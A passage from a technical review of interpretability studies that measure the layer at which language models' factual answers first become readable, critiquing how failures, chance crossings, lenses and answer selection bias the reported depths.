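Prompt E has no first-appearance depth, so a researcher who wants an average has to decide how to handle it. One option is to code it as the last layer, as *MechLens* (Gao, 2026) does for every answer that stays out of the top ten until then. In the ten-layer example, this raises the three means to 7.2, 8.0 and 8.8, although the model never recalled the answer to E and the other four prompts haven't changed. At rank 1, it also gives E the same depth as D, whose answer did reach that rank at the last layer.

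The size of the distortion is easy to calculate. If a share q of answers never appears, and the others have a mean depth of m, then

coded mean = (1 − q) · m + q · L

For first arrival at rank 1, the coded mean in the example is 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 8.0. If the model had failed on four-fifths of the prompts instead of one-fifth, the coded mean would be 9.5, even with its successes at the same depths, and it would mostly measure how often the model fails.

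A median is less sensitive to how "never" is coded. The five answers first reach rank 1 at layers 5, 6, 9, 10 and never, so the median is 9 whatever number replaces "never", as long as it comes last. The median stops working once more than half of the answers fail to appear. One can also plot the share of answers that meet the threshold at each layer instead of summarizing them in one number. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) does this, reporting how often correct and hallucinated tokens are in the top 1 and the top 5 at each layer. In the ten-layer example, the share at rank 1 would be 20% at layer 5, 40% at layer 6, 20% at layers 7 and 8, 60% at layer 9 and 80% at layer 10. The dip reflects B losing its lead, and the final value reflects the one prompt in five that failed.

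Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, keeps the two facts apart in a table, with a separate row for tokens that never reach rank 1. The table covers 204,800 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of encyclopedia text. It gives the layer of GPT-2 small at which the correct next token first ranks first under the tuned lens. Grouped into fewer rows, with layers numbered from 1, the results are:

| Where the correct token first reaches rank 1 | Share of tokens |
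|---|---|
| Embedding or layer 1 | 9.7% |
| Layers 2–5 | 5.3% |
| Layers 6–9 | 19.3% |
| Layers 10–12 | 12.6% |
| Never | 53.0% |

The table covers ordinary running text, including words like "the" and "of", so it doesn't measure the depth of factual recall. It is still a good example of how to report such measurements, because readers can recalculate the average under a different coding. If we count the embedding as layer 0, the tokens that reach rank 1 do so at layer 6.6 on average, or 55% of the way through. If we also include the tokens that never reach rank 1 and code them as layer 12, the average becomes 9.5, or 79%. Reporting only the second figure could easily give the impression that GPT-2 small usually ranks the next word first in a late layer, when in more than half of the cases it never ranks it first.

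The same table shows that the correct word can reach first place and then lose it. The rows for the layers add up to 46.9% of tokens, but the model's final output is correct for only 39.0%. So for 7.9% of all tokens, or about one in six of those where the correct word ever ranks first, it has lost first place by the output. Balogh calls the measure "first lock-in", which makes first place sound more permanent than it is.

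### Keeping only the correct answers

Gupta and colleagues leave out the prompts that the model gets wrong in their study of factual recall, which draws on a collection of 9,218 facts called MQuAKE. They do this because, with correct answers, they know in advance which tokens to look for and how many there are. A model might instead continue "The capital of USA is" with "the best city in the world", which contains no answer to follow. If it continues with "New York and it is awesome", someone has to decide where the answer stops.

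The resulting depth describes only successful recall. Suppose we replace E with a prompt on which the right answer reaches rank 1 at layer 7, but a wrong answer overtakes it at layer 9. The model would still fail, but for a very different reason, and the averages over A to D would not change.

Selection also complicates comparisons between models. If a second ten-layer model matches the first on A to D and also gets E right, with the answer reaching rank 1 at layer 10, its mean first-appearance depth over correct answers is 8.0, against 7.5 for the first model. The second model appears slower only because it also answers E correctly. Gupta and colleagues' prompt sets differ between models too, with 1,385 prompts with single-token answers for GPT-2 XL and 1,868 for Llama 3-8B. The imbalance is much greater within GPT-2 XL, where they measure the first token of two-token answers on 285 prompts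 and the second on 2,190. Any difference in depth between first and second tokens could therefore come partly from a difference in the facts. Comparing only the prompts that belong to both sets would rule this out.

Gupta and colleagues looked at wrong answers separately. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5, to pick out the continuations that were real but mistaken answers and mark where each one ended, then followed those answers through the layers. For correct answers, they had found that answers of several tokens need more layers on average than single-token ones, but this did not hold for the mistaken answers. So a pattern found in successful recall may not carry over to failures. This check doesn't show what happened to the *right* answer on those prompts. The model's top choice is at rank 1 by the last layer at the latest, so following the model's own answers can never produce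 a case like E.

### Crossings by chance

First-appearance depth is also biased, making recall look earlier than it is. The researcher knows the correct answer, checks its rank at every layer and records the first success, so if the answer ranks high enough by chance at an early layer, that layer counts as its first appearance.

Suppose that from layer 4 to layer 8 the model's state encodes only that the next word should be a capital city. The readout's top twenty places are filled by twenty capitals, including "Paris", in a random order at each layer. "Paris" then has a 50% chance of being in the top ten at any one layer. If the layers are independent, its chance of getting there at least once in five layers is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, and its chance of reaching rank 1 at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Real layers aren't independent, because most of the state carries over from one to the next,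 so "Paris" would cross the threshold by chance less often. But chance crossings are still more likely in a deeper model or with a looser threshold. Stable depth filters out many of them, because the answer has to stay within the threshold until the output, but it also discards some genuine early appearances.

A more direct check is to track decoys, which are wrong answers of the same type, like those Ruscio and Thompson used. On the France prompt, these could be "Rome", "Madrid" and "Vienna". In the scenario above, each would enter the top ten as often as "Paris", which would show that the early crossings reflect the type of answer and not the fact.

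The decoys need the same chances to score well as the answer. Ruscio and Thompson ensure this by comparing the answer's best score with each decoy's best score over the same middle layers, even if the two peaks come at different layers. They exclude any decoy that shares a first token with one of the correct answer's names. Their test shows whether an answer stands out somewhere in that range, but not at what depth. To find the depth, a researcher could plot the share of correct answers that have appeared by each layer, do the same for the decoys, and look for the layer where the two curves separate.

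Decoys of the same type don't control for how common a word is. "Paris" appears in text far more often than "Vaduz", the capital of Liechtenstein, and might outrank it on any prompt whose answer is a capital. Changing the country in the prompt can reveal this. If "Paris" beats "Vaduz" by the same margin when the prompt is about Italy, its lead on the France prompt is no evidence that the model has recalled anything about France.

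## The depths at which correct answers appear

Gupta and colleagues find that in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, single-token answers to factual prompts first appear around layer 15 on average. Gao reports an average of 30.8 for the same model. Both studies decode the final position after every layer, but they use different questions and lenses, and they treat the model's failures in opposite ways.

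### Facts the model gets right

Gupta and colleagues gave four models prompts from MQuAKE, such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", and analyzed only correct answers. They decoded every layer with the tuned lens and recorded the earliest layer at which each token of the answer crossed a given rank.

Single-token answers appear around layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 of 32 in Llama 3-8B, which is 47% and 63% of the way through. When the answer has several tokens, the first one appears around layer 25. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the averages are about layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. These averages come from the following numbers of prompts:

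| Model | One-token answers | Two-token answers (1st / 2nd token) | Three-token answers (1st / 2nd / 3rd token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,385 | 285 / 2,190 | 98 / 480 / 631 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,397 | 353 / 2,085 | 409 / 846 / 924 |
| Llama 2-7B | 1,705 | 820 / 2,260 | 320 / 710 / 690 |
| Llama 3-8B | 1,868 | 1,086 / 2,378 | 353 / 756 / 724 |

The plots cover a range of rank thresholds, and the text doesn't specify which one these depths for facts refer to. But it describes the later tokens as becoming "top-ranked" sooner, which suggests rank 1. If the depths refer to a looser threshold, the answers reach first place later than layers 15 and 20.

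The fall from layer 27 to layer 12 within an answer is weak evidence about recall. When the model predicts the third token of "New York City", the prompt already ends in "New York", and "City" is a likely continuation whether or not the text is about a statue. Only the first token requires the model to connect the statue with the city. Gupta and colleagues interpret the pattern similarly, suggesting that the first token takes more layers because the model must choose the direction of the answer. They add that the model may already prepare later tokens while it computes the first.

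The first token of a longer answer appears about ten layers later than a single-token answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that longer answers are harder to recall because the model has to anticipate the tokens that will complete them. Word frequency could also produce such a gap. Tokenizers tend to give common words a token of their own, so the single-token answers are probably more familiar names, which may start higher in the ranking on any prompt. The study has no decoys that would separate the two explanations.

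The stable depths follow the same pattern, with later tokens of an answer settling at earlier layers than the first token. This supports the ordering, but it doesn't show that answers are stable from layer 15 or 20.

They also ran an early-decoding test, which measures each layer's match rate, the share of prompts on which the layer's top token under the tuned lens is the same as the model's final choice. For someone who wants to stop the model early, this is more useful than an average depth, because many answers can arrive at layer 25 even when the average is 15. They plot the match rates for facts but don't give the numbers in the text.

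For each part of speech, Gupta and colleagues gave each model 100,000 passages of ordinary Wikipedia text, cut off at random points, and tracked the rank of the model's final prediction at each layer. Function words such as "the" and "of" first reach rank 1 around layer 5 of 32, and punctuation is also early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives come much later. The researchers conclude that models use more layers for harder predictions. But the tuned lens often ranks very common words first in early layers, whatever the passage. When the final prediction is "the", this default is correct from the start. Function words may therefore appear early because the model had nothing to look up, so their depth is a poor measure of how fast a model can look up a fact.

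Part of this pattern also holds for wrong answers. In all four models, the second token of a two-token mistake appears at an earlier layer than the first, and the third token of a three-token mistake also appears at an earlier layer than the first. Longer mistakes don't need more layers than single-token ones, and Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because starting a multi-token answer takes the model less effort when the answer is wrong. They haven't tested this, and the prompts that produce mistakes may differ in many ways from those that produce correct answers.

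### Answers that stay out of the top ten

Gao measured first appearance on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods. *MechLens* applies the logit lens at each layer and looks for the first token of the correct answer. Its "factual emergence point" is the first layer at which that token ranks in the top ten, or the last layer, L, if it doesn't rank there earlier. Gao calls the result "late crystallization" because, in most of the models, most correct answers don't reach the top ten before the last layer.

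Because of this coding, the published averages mix the share q of answers assigned to the last layer with the mean depth m of the rest, which is

m = (published mean − q · L) / (1 − q)

and applying this to each model gives the last column below.

| Model | Layers | Published mean | Not in the top 10 before the last layer | Mean for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 30.8 (96%) | 93.4% | 13.8 (43%) |
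| Gemma-7B | 28 | 27.4 (98%) | 89.8% | 22.1 (79%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 27.3 (98%) | 85.9% | 23.0 (82%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 46.0 (96%) | 77.7% | 39.0 (81%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 29.4 (92%) | 71.0% | 23.0 (72%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 26.3 (82%) | 27.1% | 24.2 (76%) |

In every model except Pythia-6.9B, the correct answers that appear before the last layer still appear fairly late, between 72% and 82% of the way through the layers. The published means differ mostly because the models differ in how many answers appear only at the last layer.

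Some answers in that group may enter the top ten at the last layer, as the word "crystallization" implies, and others may never enter it, even in the model's output. Gao lists both under "final / never" and doesn't report how many answers are in the top ten at the output. Without that number, readers can't use the published means to distinguish late recall from failed recall.

Failure is probably common. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where a model is right if it gives the one correct option the highest probability, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are right on 19–22% of questions. This doesn't determine how many failures there are, because a model can rank a falsehood above the truth and still have the truth in its top ten.

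The choice of token is also a problem. Many reference answers in TruthfulQA are whole sentences that may start with "The" or "No", and a model can give the same information in a reply that starts differently. Gao checked later tokens on 100 questions and found that their average depth differed by less than half a layer. In Gupta and colleagues' correct answers, later tokens appear 7 to 15 layers earlier than the first. One would expect a similar drop if the models were producing the TruthfulQA answers. Otherwise, most tokens would get the value L whatever their position, and the averages would hardly differ.

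### The controls in MechLens

Gao checks the result with other thresholds. When the threshold rises from 10 to 100 in Qwen2.5-7B, 64.7% of answers remain in the last-layer group, so narrow misses don't explain most of them. At a threshold of 1, the group includes all 817 answers, so no correct first token ranked highest at any layer before the last.

As another check, Gao replaced the logit lens with affine maps trained for Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 samples of encyclopedia text and repeated the measurement. The last-layer group made up 85.7% of answers, compared with 85.9% under the logit lens, and Gao concludes that the finding isn't an artifact of the method.

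The lenses agree less than those two percentages suggest. They gave the same depth for 74.9% of questions. An answer in the last-layer group under both lenses has a depth of 28 under both, so at most 74.9% of answers can be in both groups. At least 10.8% of answers were therefore in the group under the tuned lens but appeared earlier under the logit lens. Only 14.1% of answers appeared earlier under the logit lens, so at least three-quarters of those were in the last-layer group under the tuned lens.

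The depths also changed under the tuned lens. The published mean is 25.1, which puts the answers that appeared before the last layer at about layer 8 on average, compared with layer 23 under the logit lens. Layer 8 of 28 is suspiciously early for recalling a fact. An average near there would be expected if many of the tracked tokens were common opening words, which the tuned lens favors in early layers.

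Gao also removed the final normalization from Qwen2.5-7B, found that correct answers appeared at the same depths, and took this as evidence that late crystallization is a property of the residual stream. But if the ablation removed only the division by a positive number, the ranks would have stayed the same whether or not that conclusion is correct.

To test whether late appearance is specific to facts, Gao had the models label the sentiment of sentences from the standard SST-2 dataset, without examples, and tracked the correct label in the same way. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share in the last-layer group fell from 84.9% on factual questions to 0.5% on sentiment, and in Mistral-7B it fell from 26.8% to 2.0%. Llama-3.1-8B changed less, from 70.4% to 49.5%. In Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B, the share rose to 100%.

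Gao leaves those two models out of the comparison because they can't do the task without examples. That is reasonable for testing whether facts are special, but the excluded results help in interpreting the measure. When Pythia-6.9B can't do a task, the method classifies 100% of the answers as late. An inability to do the task could also explain the 93.4% on TruthfulQA.

A pilot with an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B also suggests that the last-layer group reflects failure, or at least a mismatch between the tracked token and the reply. The group shrank from 85.9% to 37.3%, but by the same calculation the remaining answers moved only from about layer 23 to layer 24. Instruction training seems to have made many more answers visible without making them appear earlier.

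On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Gao found that an even larger share of correct answers, 98.2%, stayed out of Qwen2.5-7B's top ten until the last layer. The test covered 1,200 questions from 24 subjects, and the share differed little between science and the humanities. Gupta and colleagues used the same benchmark on their four models, but put four solved questions in each prompt and tracked the answer letters. The valid letters usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the model. Much of the difference between the two results probably comes from the prompts and the tracked tokens, since the solved questions make a letter the likely reply.

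### Pythia-6.9B in both studies

The missing number in *MechLens* determines how much of the gap on Pythia-6.9B its treatment of failures can explain. Let r be the share of answers that reach the top ten at any layer, including the last. The published mean is 1.2 layers short of 32, and all of that shortfall comes from answers that appeared before the last layer. Dropping the answers that never appear spreads the same shortfall over a share r of the questions, so the mean for the answers that do appear is

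32 − 1.2 / r

| Share that ever reaches the top 10 (r) | Mean depth of those answers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30.8 |
| 50% | 29.6 |
| 20% | 26.0 |
| 10% | 20.0 |
| 7% | 14.9 |

If every answer reaches the top ten by the output, there are no failures, so assigning them the last layer explains none of the gap between the two studies. Removing failures would bring the mean down to layer 15 only if almost every answer in the last-layer group were a failure, leaving about 7% of answers that ever appear. If 20% appear, removing the failures would close 4.8 of the gap's 15.8 layers, or about 30%.

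But layer 15 may be the wrong comparison, because it describes single-token answers and TruthfulQA's reference answers usually have several tokens. For the first token of longer answers, Gupta and colleagues report about layer 25, or 27 in Pythia-6.9B when the answer has three tokens. The gap is then only four to six layers, and answers that never reach the top ten could explain all of it if 17–24% of the TruthfulQA answers do reach it. That range is fairly close to the other models' multiple-choice scores, though Gao gives no such score for Pythia-6.9B and the two measures aren't interchangeable.

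The lenses account for some of the remaining difference, since the logit lens tends to show answers later than the tuned lens. Balogh measured this effect on ordinary text in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. The tuned lens ranks the correct next token first in 16.2% of cases after the sixth layer, and the logit lens doesn't reach that level until the eighth, where it is right in 17.0% of cases. The gap is about one layer in later layers and disappears at the output. An effect of similar relative size would amount to three to five layers in Pythia-6.9B, though it can't be expected to carry over exactly to another model and to facts. The difference in thresholds, if anything, works in the other direction, because a correct answer should enter the top ten at an earlier layer than it reaches rank 1.

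The figure of 13.8 for the rest of Pythia-6.9B's answers is close to layer 15 but gives only weak support for it. The figure covers about 54 answers (6.6% of 817 questions), and some of those may have reached the top ten by chance.

For facts that Pythia-6.9B knows, Gupta and colleagues give the better estimate of depth, which is about halfway through the network for single-token names and around four-fifths of the way through for the start of longer ones. The average of 30.8 mostly reflects how many TruthfulQA answers the method doesn't find before the output. Gao could test this without running the model again by reporting how often the answer is in the top ten at the output.

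### Newer and larger models

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, measured four instruction-tuned models without decoding their states into the vocabulary. The study uses 2,256 facts with only 62 possible answers, all of them countries, cities, languages or sports. For each answer and layer, Rana averaged the final-position states from all the training questions to which the model gave that answer. This average is the answer's centroid. A test question about a different subject counts as readable at a layer if its state there is closest to the centroid of the answer the model goes on to give, whether right or wrong.

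The share of readable questions jumps within one layer in each model. In Llama-3.1-8B it rises from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, on the way to a peak of 94%. Rana defines the onset as the layer at which readability has covered half the distance from chance to its peak:

| Model | Onset layer | Relative depth | Readable one layer earlier | Readable at onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 47% | 32% | 71% |
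| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 71% | 28% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 | 62% | 35% | 83% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 | 62% | 35% | 74% |

Two controls help interpret how often answers are readable before the jump. When Rana shuffled the answers among questions of the same kind, 6–8% were readable. A method given only the question's spelling, which can contain clues such as a Japanese-sounding name, reached 11–18%. The states before the jump contain more information about the answer than the spelling does, perhaps general associations with the subject's name, but for most questions not enough to identify the answer.

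These onsets are easier to reach than a high rank in the full vocabulary. For a country question, the method chooses among at most 24 countries, so guessing at random would be right about 4% of the time. The method can also use information that the lenses miss. Rana took the directions that the unembedding uses for the tokens of all 62 answers, removed them from every state, and rebuilt the centroids. Readability was still 94% in Llama-3.1-8B, measured 90% of the way through the model. If similar information is present at layer 15, an answer could be identifiable there well before the logit lens ranks its name first.

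In three closely related 32-layer Llama models, the measured depth varies with the method. Rana finds an onset at layer 15 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Gupta and colleagues, using the tuned lens, place single-token answers at about layer 20 in Llama 3-8B. In the base Llama-3.1-8B, the TruthfulQA answers that enter the logit lens's top ten before the last layer do so at layer 23 on average. Gao's published mean of 29.4 also includes the answers that don't. The questions and training differ too, so the readout method can't explain the whole spread. But the earliest figure comes from the method that chooses among the fewest candidates, and the latest comes from the one that counts answers missing from the top ten as late.

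The largest model in these layer-by-layer measurements is Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, applied the logit lens to 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Their prompts contain a false statement followed by a question, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". At each layer they averaged, over 500 prompts per condition, the difference

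log P(London) − log P(Warsaw)

using the first token of each name. In every family the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

This is consistent with late recall, but it measures when the model's preference for one answer becomes visible. In the first half of the layers, both capitals could rank near the top of the vocabulary with similar probabilities. The average could also stay close to zero because some prompts favor the memorized answer and others favor the false one. And a prompt that asserts a falsehood, unlike "The capital of Poland is", creates a conflict between the memorized answer and the false one.

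*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) covers other recent models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's Phi-4. It reads the answer from the subject's tokens instead of the final position. A trained linear map converts the average hidden state of those tokens into the unembedding direction of the answer's first token. The paper uses only facts for which the model ranks that first token among its top three predictions. On facts from T-REx, a collection extracted from Wikipedia, the success rate rises through the middle layers, levels off and peaks at about 75% of depth in all three models tested.

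A peak comes later than a first appearance, so the 75% isn't comparable with the depths above. An answer that is easy to read at "France" three-quarters of the way through the model may have become readable there much earlier, and the final position may have received the necessary information before the peak. The map also succeeds on some facts at layer 0, before the model has done any processing, which shows that the map itself has learned some associations between names and answers.

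### Popularity

None of these studies reports first-appearance depth by the popularity of the subject, so they do not show whether a model retrieves the capital of France in fewer layers than the birthplace of an obscure poet. Rana comes closest, drawing subjects in roughly equal numbers from three bands based on whether Wikipedia covers them in 1–4, 5–19 or at least 20 languages. But the published onsets combine all three bands.

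The evidence on popularity concerns whether recall succeeds. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked them against databases. They fitted the quality of the references with

quality = σ(α · log₁₀ P + β · log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, these two quantities explained 60% of the variance. The study scores finished references and doesn't look at layers.

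Fouilhé and colleagues examined whether a country's popularity affects the answer when the prompt contains a false statement. In 17 of the 31 models, the memorized capital won clearly more often for countries whose names are common in text. Qwen3-32B showed practically no such relation. They suggest that a model trained on far more text may store even rare facts robustly, or that their word counts, which come from a general text collection, don't match the model's training data. These results concern which answer wins at the output.

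Even a direct comparison of popular and obscure facts could mislead. If a study keeps only correct answers, its obscure facts are the ones the model happened to learn well, which could shrink or hide a real difference in depth. Common answers also start out higher in the ranking. A study could reduce this second problem by comparing famous and obscure people born in the same city, which keeps the answer token constant while the subject's popularity varies.

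### Relation type

The depth at which an answer appears seems to depend on the kind of fact, but the measurements don't isolate this effect. In Gao's results for Qwen2.5-7B, answers to questions about logical falsehoods appear at layer 22.1 of 28 on average, while those about history, psychology and weather all average exactly 28.0. Gao infers that models can compute some answers in intermediate layers but produce memorized ones only at the end. However, an average of exactly 28.0 means that every answer in the category was assigned to the last layer, which would also happen if the model never produced the expected first token. Answers to logic questions might also appear earlier because they more often begin with a predictable word such as "Yes" or "No".

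In Rana's study, readability jumps by 41–52 percentage points at the onset for countries, cities and languages, but by only 7–19 points for sports. Sports answers therefore become readable less abruptly, though not necessarily earlier or later. Sports are the only answers in the set that aren't names, but they also have the fewest candidates and come from a single type of question, so Rana can't tell which of these differences is responsible.

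*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) scores whole relations in seven models by the typical rank of the model's answer when a reader decodes it from the subject's state. These ranks don't show whether a relation that is easier to decode also becomes decodable at an earlier layer.

The depth can vary widely between individual examples. In GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers, Balogh reports that "Lincoln", following "Abraham", ranks first after the first layer, that "moon" overtakes "planet" in the eleventh, and that "second", in a prompt about the speed of light, reaches first place only in the twelfth. "Abraham Lincoln" is a fixed phrase, so "Lincoln" probably ranks first early because of word association. A proper test of whether relation type affects depth would have to match the relations for the popularity of their subjects, the frequency of their answers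 and the number of plausible candidates.

### Model size

Larger models recall more facts, but there is no consistent sign that they do so at a different relative depth. Gao compared Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-14B and reported that answers entered the top ten at a mean of 97.5% and 95.8% of depth, respectively. Both means are so close to the maximum that they could hardly differ by much. The averages without the last-layer group are more informative and are also almost equal, at 82% of 28 layers and 81% of 48. If this holds up, the larger model takes about 16 more layers to bring an answer into the top ten. However, these two averages cover different sets of questions, 14.1% of the total in the smaller model and 22.3% in the larger.

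Rana's two Llama models differ more, with the onset at 62% of depth in the 1-billion-parameter model and 47% in the 8-billion-parameter model. In Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly as large as the bigger Llama, the onset is at 71%. Differences between families are thus at least as large as the study's only within-family difference, and two models are too few to establish a trend with size. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* reports peaks at roughly similar relative depths in models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

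Bau Lab's *Evolution of LLM Stages* reports a similar result from an experiment that blocks attention from the subject to the final position at different layers. In every model size tested, accuracy drops when the blocked layers are between 40% and 70% of the way through the model. This range reflects where information moves between positions, so an answer may become readable at a somewhat later layer.

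To measure how model size affects first-appearance depth, a study would have to follow the same facts, with the same reader, through several models from one family. Averaging over each model's own correct answers isn't enough, because the averages would cover very different sets of facts. On simple factual prompts without a false statement, Fouilhé and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 13% in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to 53% in the 12-billion-parameter one.

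## What happens before the answer becomes readable

Most of the depths reported so far are the layers at which the answer becomes readable at the final position. Before that, the model may have been computing the answer at the subject position for many layers, or may already have encoded it in a form that the readout doesn't rank first.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this earlier processing in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J. They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" and kept only those each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. On their account, early MLPs first add information about Beats Music at the last token of its name. Meanwhile, the final position picks up the ownership relation. Attention heads in later layers then use the relation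 to extract "Apple" from the information about Beats Music.

### Building up the subject

To see what the model gathers, Geva and colleagues decoded the state at the subject position with the logit lens and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. They then counted how many were words that Wikipedia uses when it discusses the subject:

attributes rate = (top-50 tokens that are in A_s) / 50

A_s is a set of tokens from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention subject s, excluding common words and very short tokens. For GPT-2 XL it averages 1,154 tokens, about 2.3% of the vocabulary, so a random ranking would give a rate of about 2%.

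The rate at the subject position rises through the layers to nearly 50% in both models, well above the rate at the other measured positions. For the hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 25 of GPT-2 XL include "Jr", "Sr" and "Era", which fit almost any man's name. By layer 35 they include "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers". Little of this information comes from the embeddings. When Geva and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a subject's tokens and decoded the result, the rate was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J.

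"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested where a subject's attributes come from by setting the outputs of ten consecutive MLP or attention layers to zero at the subject position. In GPT-2 XL, removing early MLP outputs cut the attributes rate at layer 40 (the share of top-ranked tokens in the readout that relate to the subject) by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

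A high attributes rate may show little more than that the model has identified the kind of thing the subject is. Words such as "NHL" appear in articles about any hockey player. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens at layer 40 include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Scoring each subject's tokens against the Wikipedia paragraphs of a similar subject could separate facts about one person from associations with a region or a profession.

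The attributes rate also doesn't measure whether the model uses any of this information. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* gives evidence that it does, from a causal tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 statements. Restoring the last subject token's state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

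The restored state, like any patched state, may carry only the subject's name. Meng and colleagues therefore restored states again while fixing the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the noisy run. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, but states from higher layers kept most of theirs. The effect of an early state therefore depends more on the MLPs after it than the effect of a later state does, as one would expect if the MLPs in between retrieve facts about the subject. The comparison is somewhat biased toward this conclusion, because fewer MLPs follow a later state, so fixing their outputs reduces its effect less.

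Restoring a state has the largest effect less than a third of the way through GPT-2 XL. If Meng and colleagues are right about the cause, the model starts retrieving facts at the subject position long before most readouts at the final position show an answer.

### What attention moves to the final position

Since attention is the only route between positions, blocking it at particular layers shows when the final position needs information from the subject. Geva and colleagues call this attention knockout. For a chosen earlier position, they set the final position's attention score to −∞ before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. They do this for all heads in a window of layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information can more easily cross just before or after a narrower window.

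Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked at earlier layers. Blocking all but one of the subject's tokens usually left the prediction unchanged if the unblocked token was the subject's last, which supports reading the subject at that token.

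Some of the 60% drop is unrelated to factual recall. Blocking the first token of a prompt hurts these models whatever the token is, and many of the prompts begin with the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first position open, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40%. In GPT-J, blocking the relation's tokens somewhere between layers 5 and 20 had lowered the probability by about 20%, but it lowered it by less than 5% when the first position was open. The separate peaks for relation and subject remained.

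The knockouts show when information crosses but not whether it is the subject's name or the answer. To find out, Geva and colleagues decoded the vector that each attention layer adds at the final position, separately from the rest of the state. They count an "extraction event" when the top token of that vector is the token the model finally predicts. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one such event:

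| Component and blocked positions | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, subject blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, all other tokens blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| MLP, nothing blocked | 31.3% | 41% |

In about 70% of prompts, some attention layer writes a vector that decodes directly to the answer. This happens in the same upper layers where blocking attention to the subject hurts the prediction most. It still happens in about 30% of prompts when the final position can't attend to the subject, possibly because attention has already copied information from the subject to the words after it.

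The answer is much harder to read out at the subject position. When an attention layer extracted the answer, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in a readout of the subject's state. A few very poor ranks could account for much of that average, but the average still suggests that a top-ten threshold at the subject position would often miss an answer that attention can already extract.

The heads supply part of the answer themselves. Multiplying a head's weight matrices with the embeddings gives an estimate of which output tokens the head promotes when it attends to a given input token. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the answer among its top ten tokens for some part of the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings are spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. One head maps "iPod" to "Apple". Another maps "van" to "Amsterdam",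 which is the right answer for the theologian Philippus van Limborch, but the head would also promote "Amsterdam" for many other people with Dutch names.

Retrieval has no single starting point in these models. MLPs add information about the subject from the early layers on, and some attention heads add more as they move that information. When Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's state at later attention layers with its state from an early layer, extraction fell by up to 50%. This suggests that processing at the subject position helps, but that heads can sometimes extract an answer without most of it.

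### The country before the capital

Readouts at the final position sometimes show the subject's name first and then the answer. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland after giving it one solved example. The model has 24 layers, numbered from 0. Up to layer 11, the logit lens gives nonsense. "Poland" ranks first from layer 15 to layer 18, and "Warsaw" ranks first from layer 19 to the end. The answer therefore appears at the 20th layer, 83% of the way through.

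Merullo and colleagues found the same switch from subject to answer in most of the six models they tested, the largest of which was BLOOM with 176 billion parameters. They also found it on tasks such as putting verbs into the past tense. The switch typically comes about two-thirds of the way through the model. The order agrees with what Lv and colleagues saw in GPT-2 small.

They also ran a version of the Poland prompt that states the capital before asking for it, so the model only has to copy the word. "Warsaw" then ranks first from layer 16 (the seventeenth of 24), three layers earlier than when the model has to recall it. This is a single example, but it is a useful comparison for any depth measurement. If even a copied answer takes that many layers to become readable, looking up the fact can't account for most of the depth at which a recalled answer appears in the same readout.

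To test the step from country to capital, Merullo and colleagues saved the vector that the MLP in layer 19 adds on the Poland prompt. They then gave the model a repeating text, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which leads it to predict "China" and contains no hint of a request for a capital. When they replaced the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the model's top prediction changed to "Beijing".

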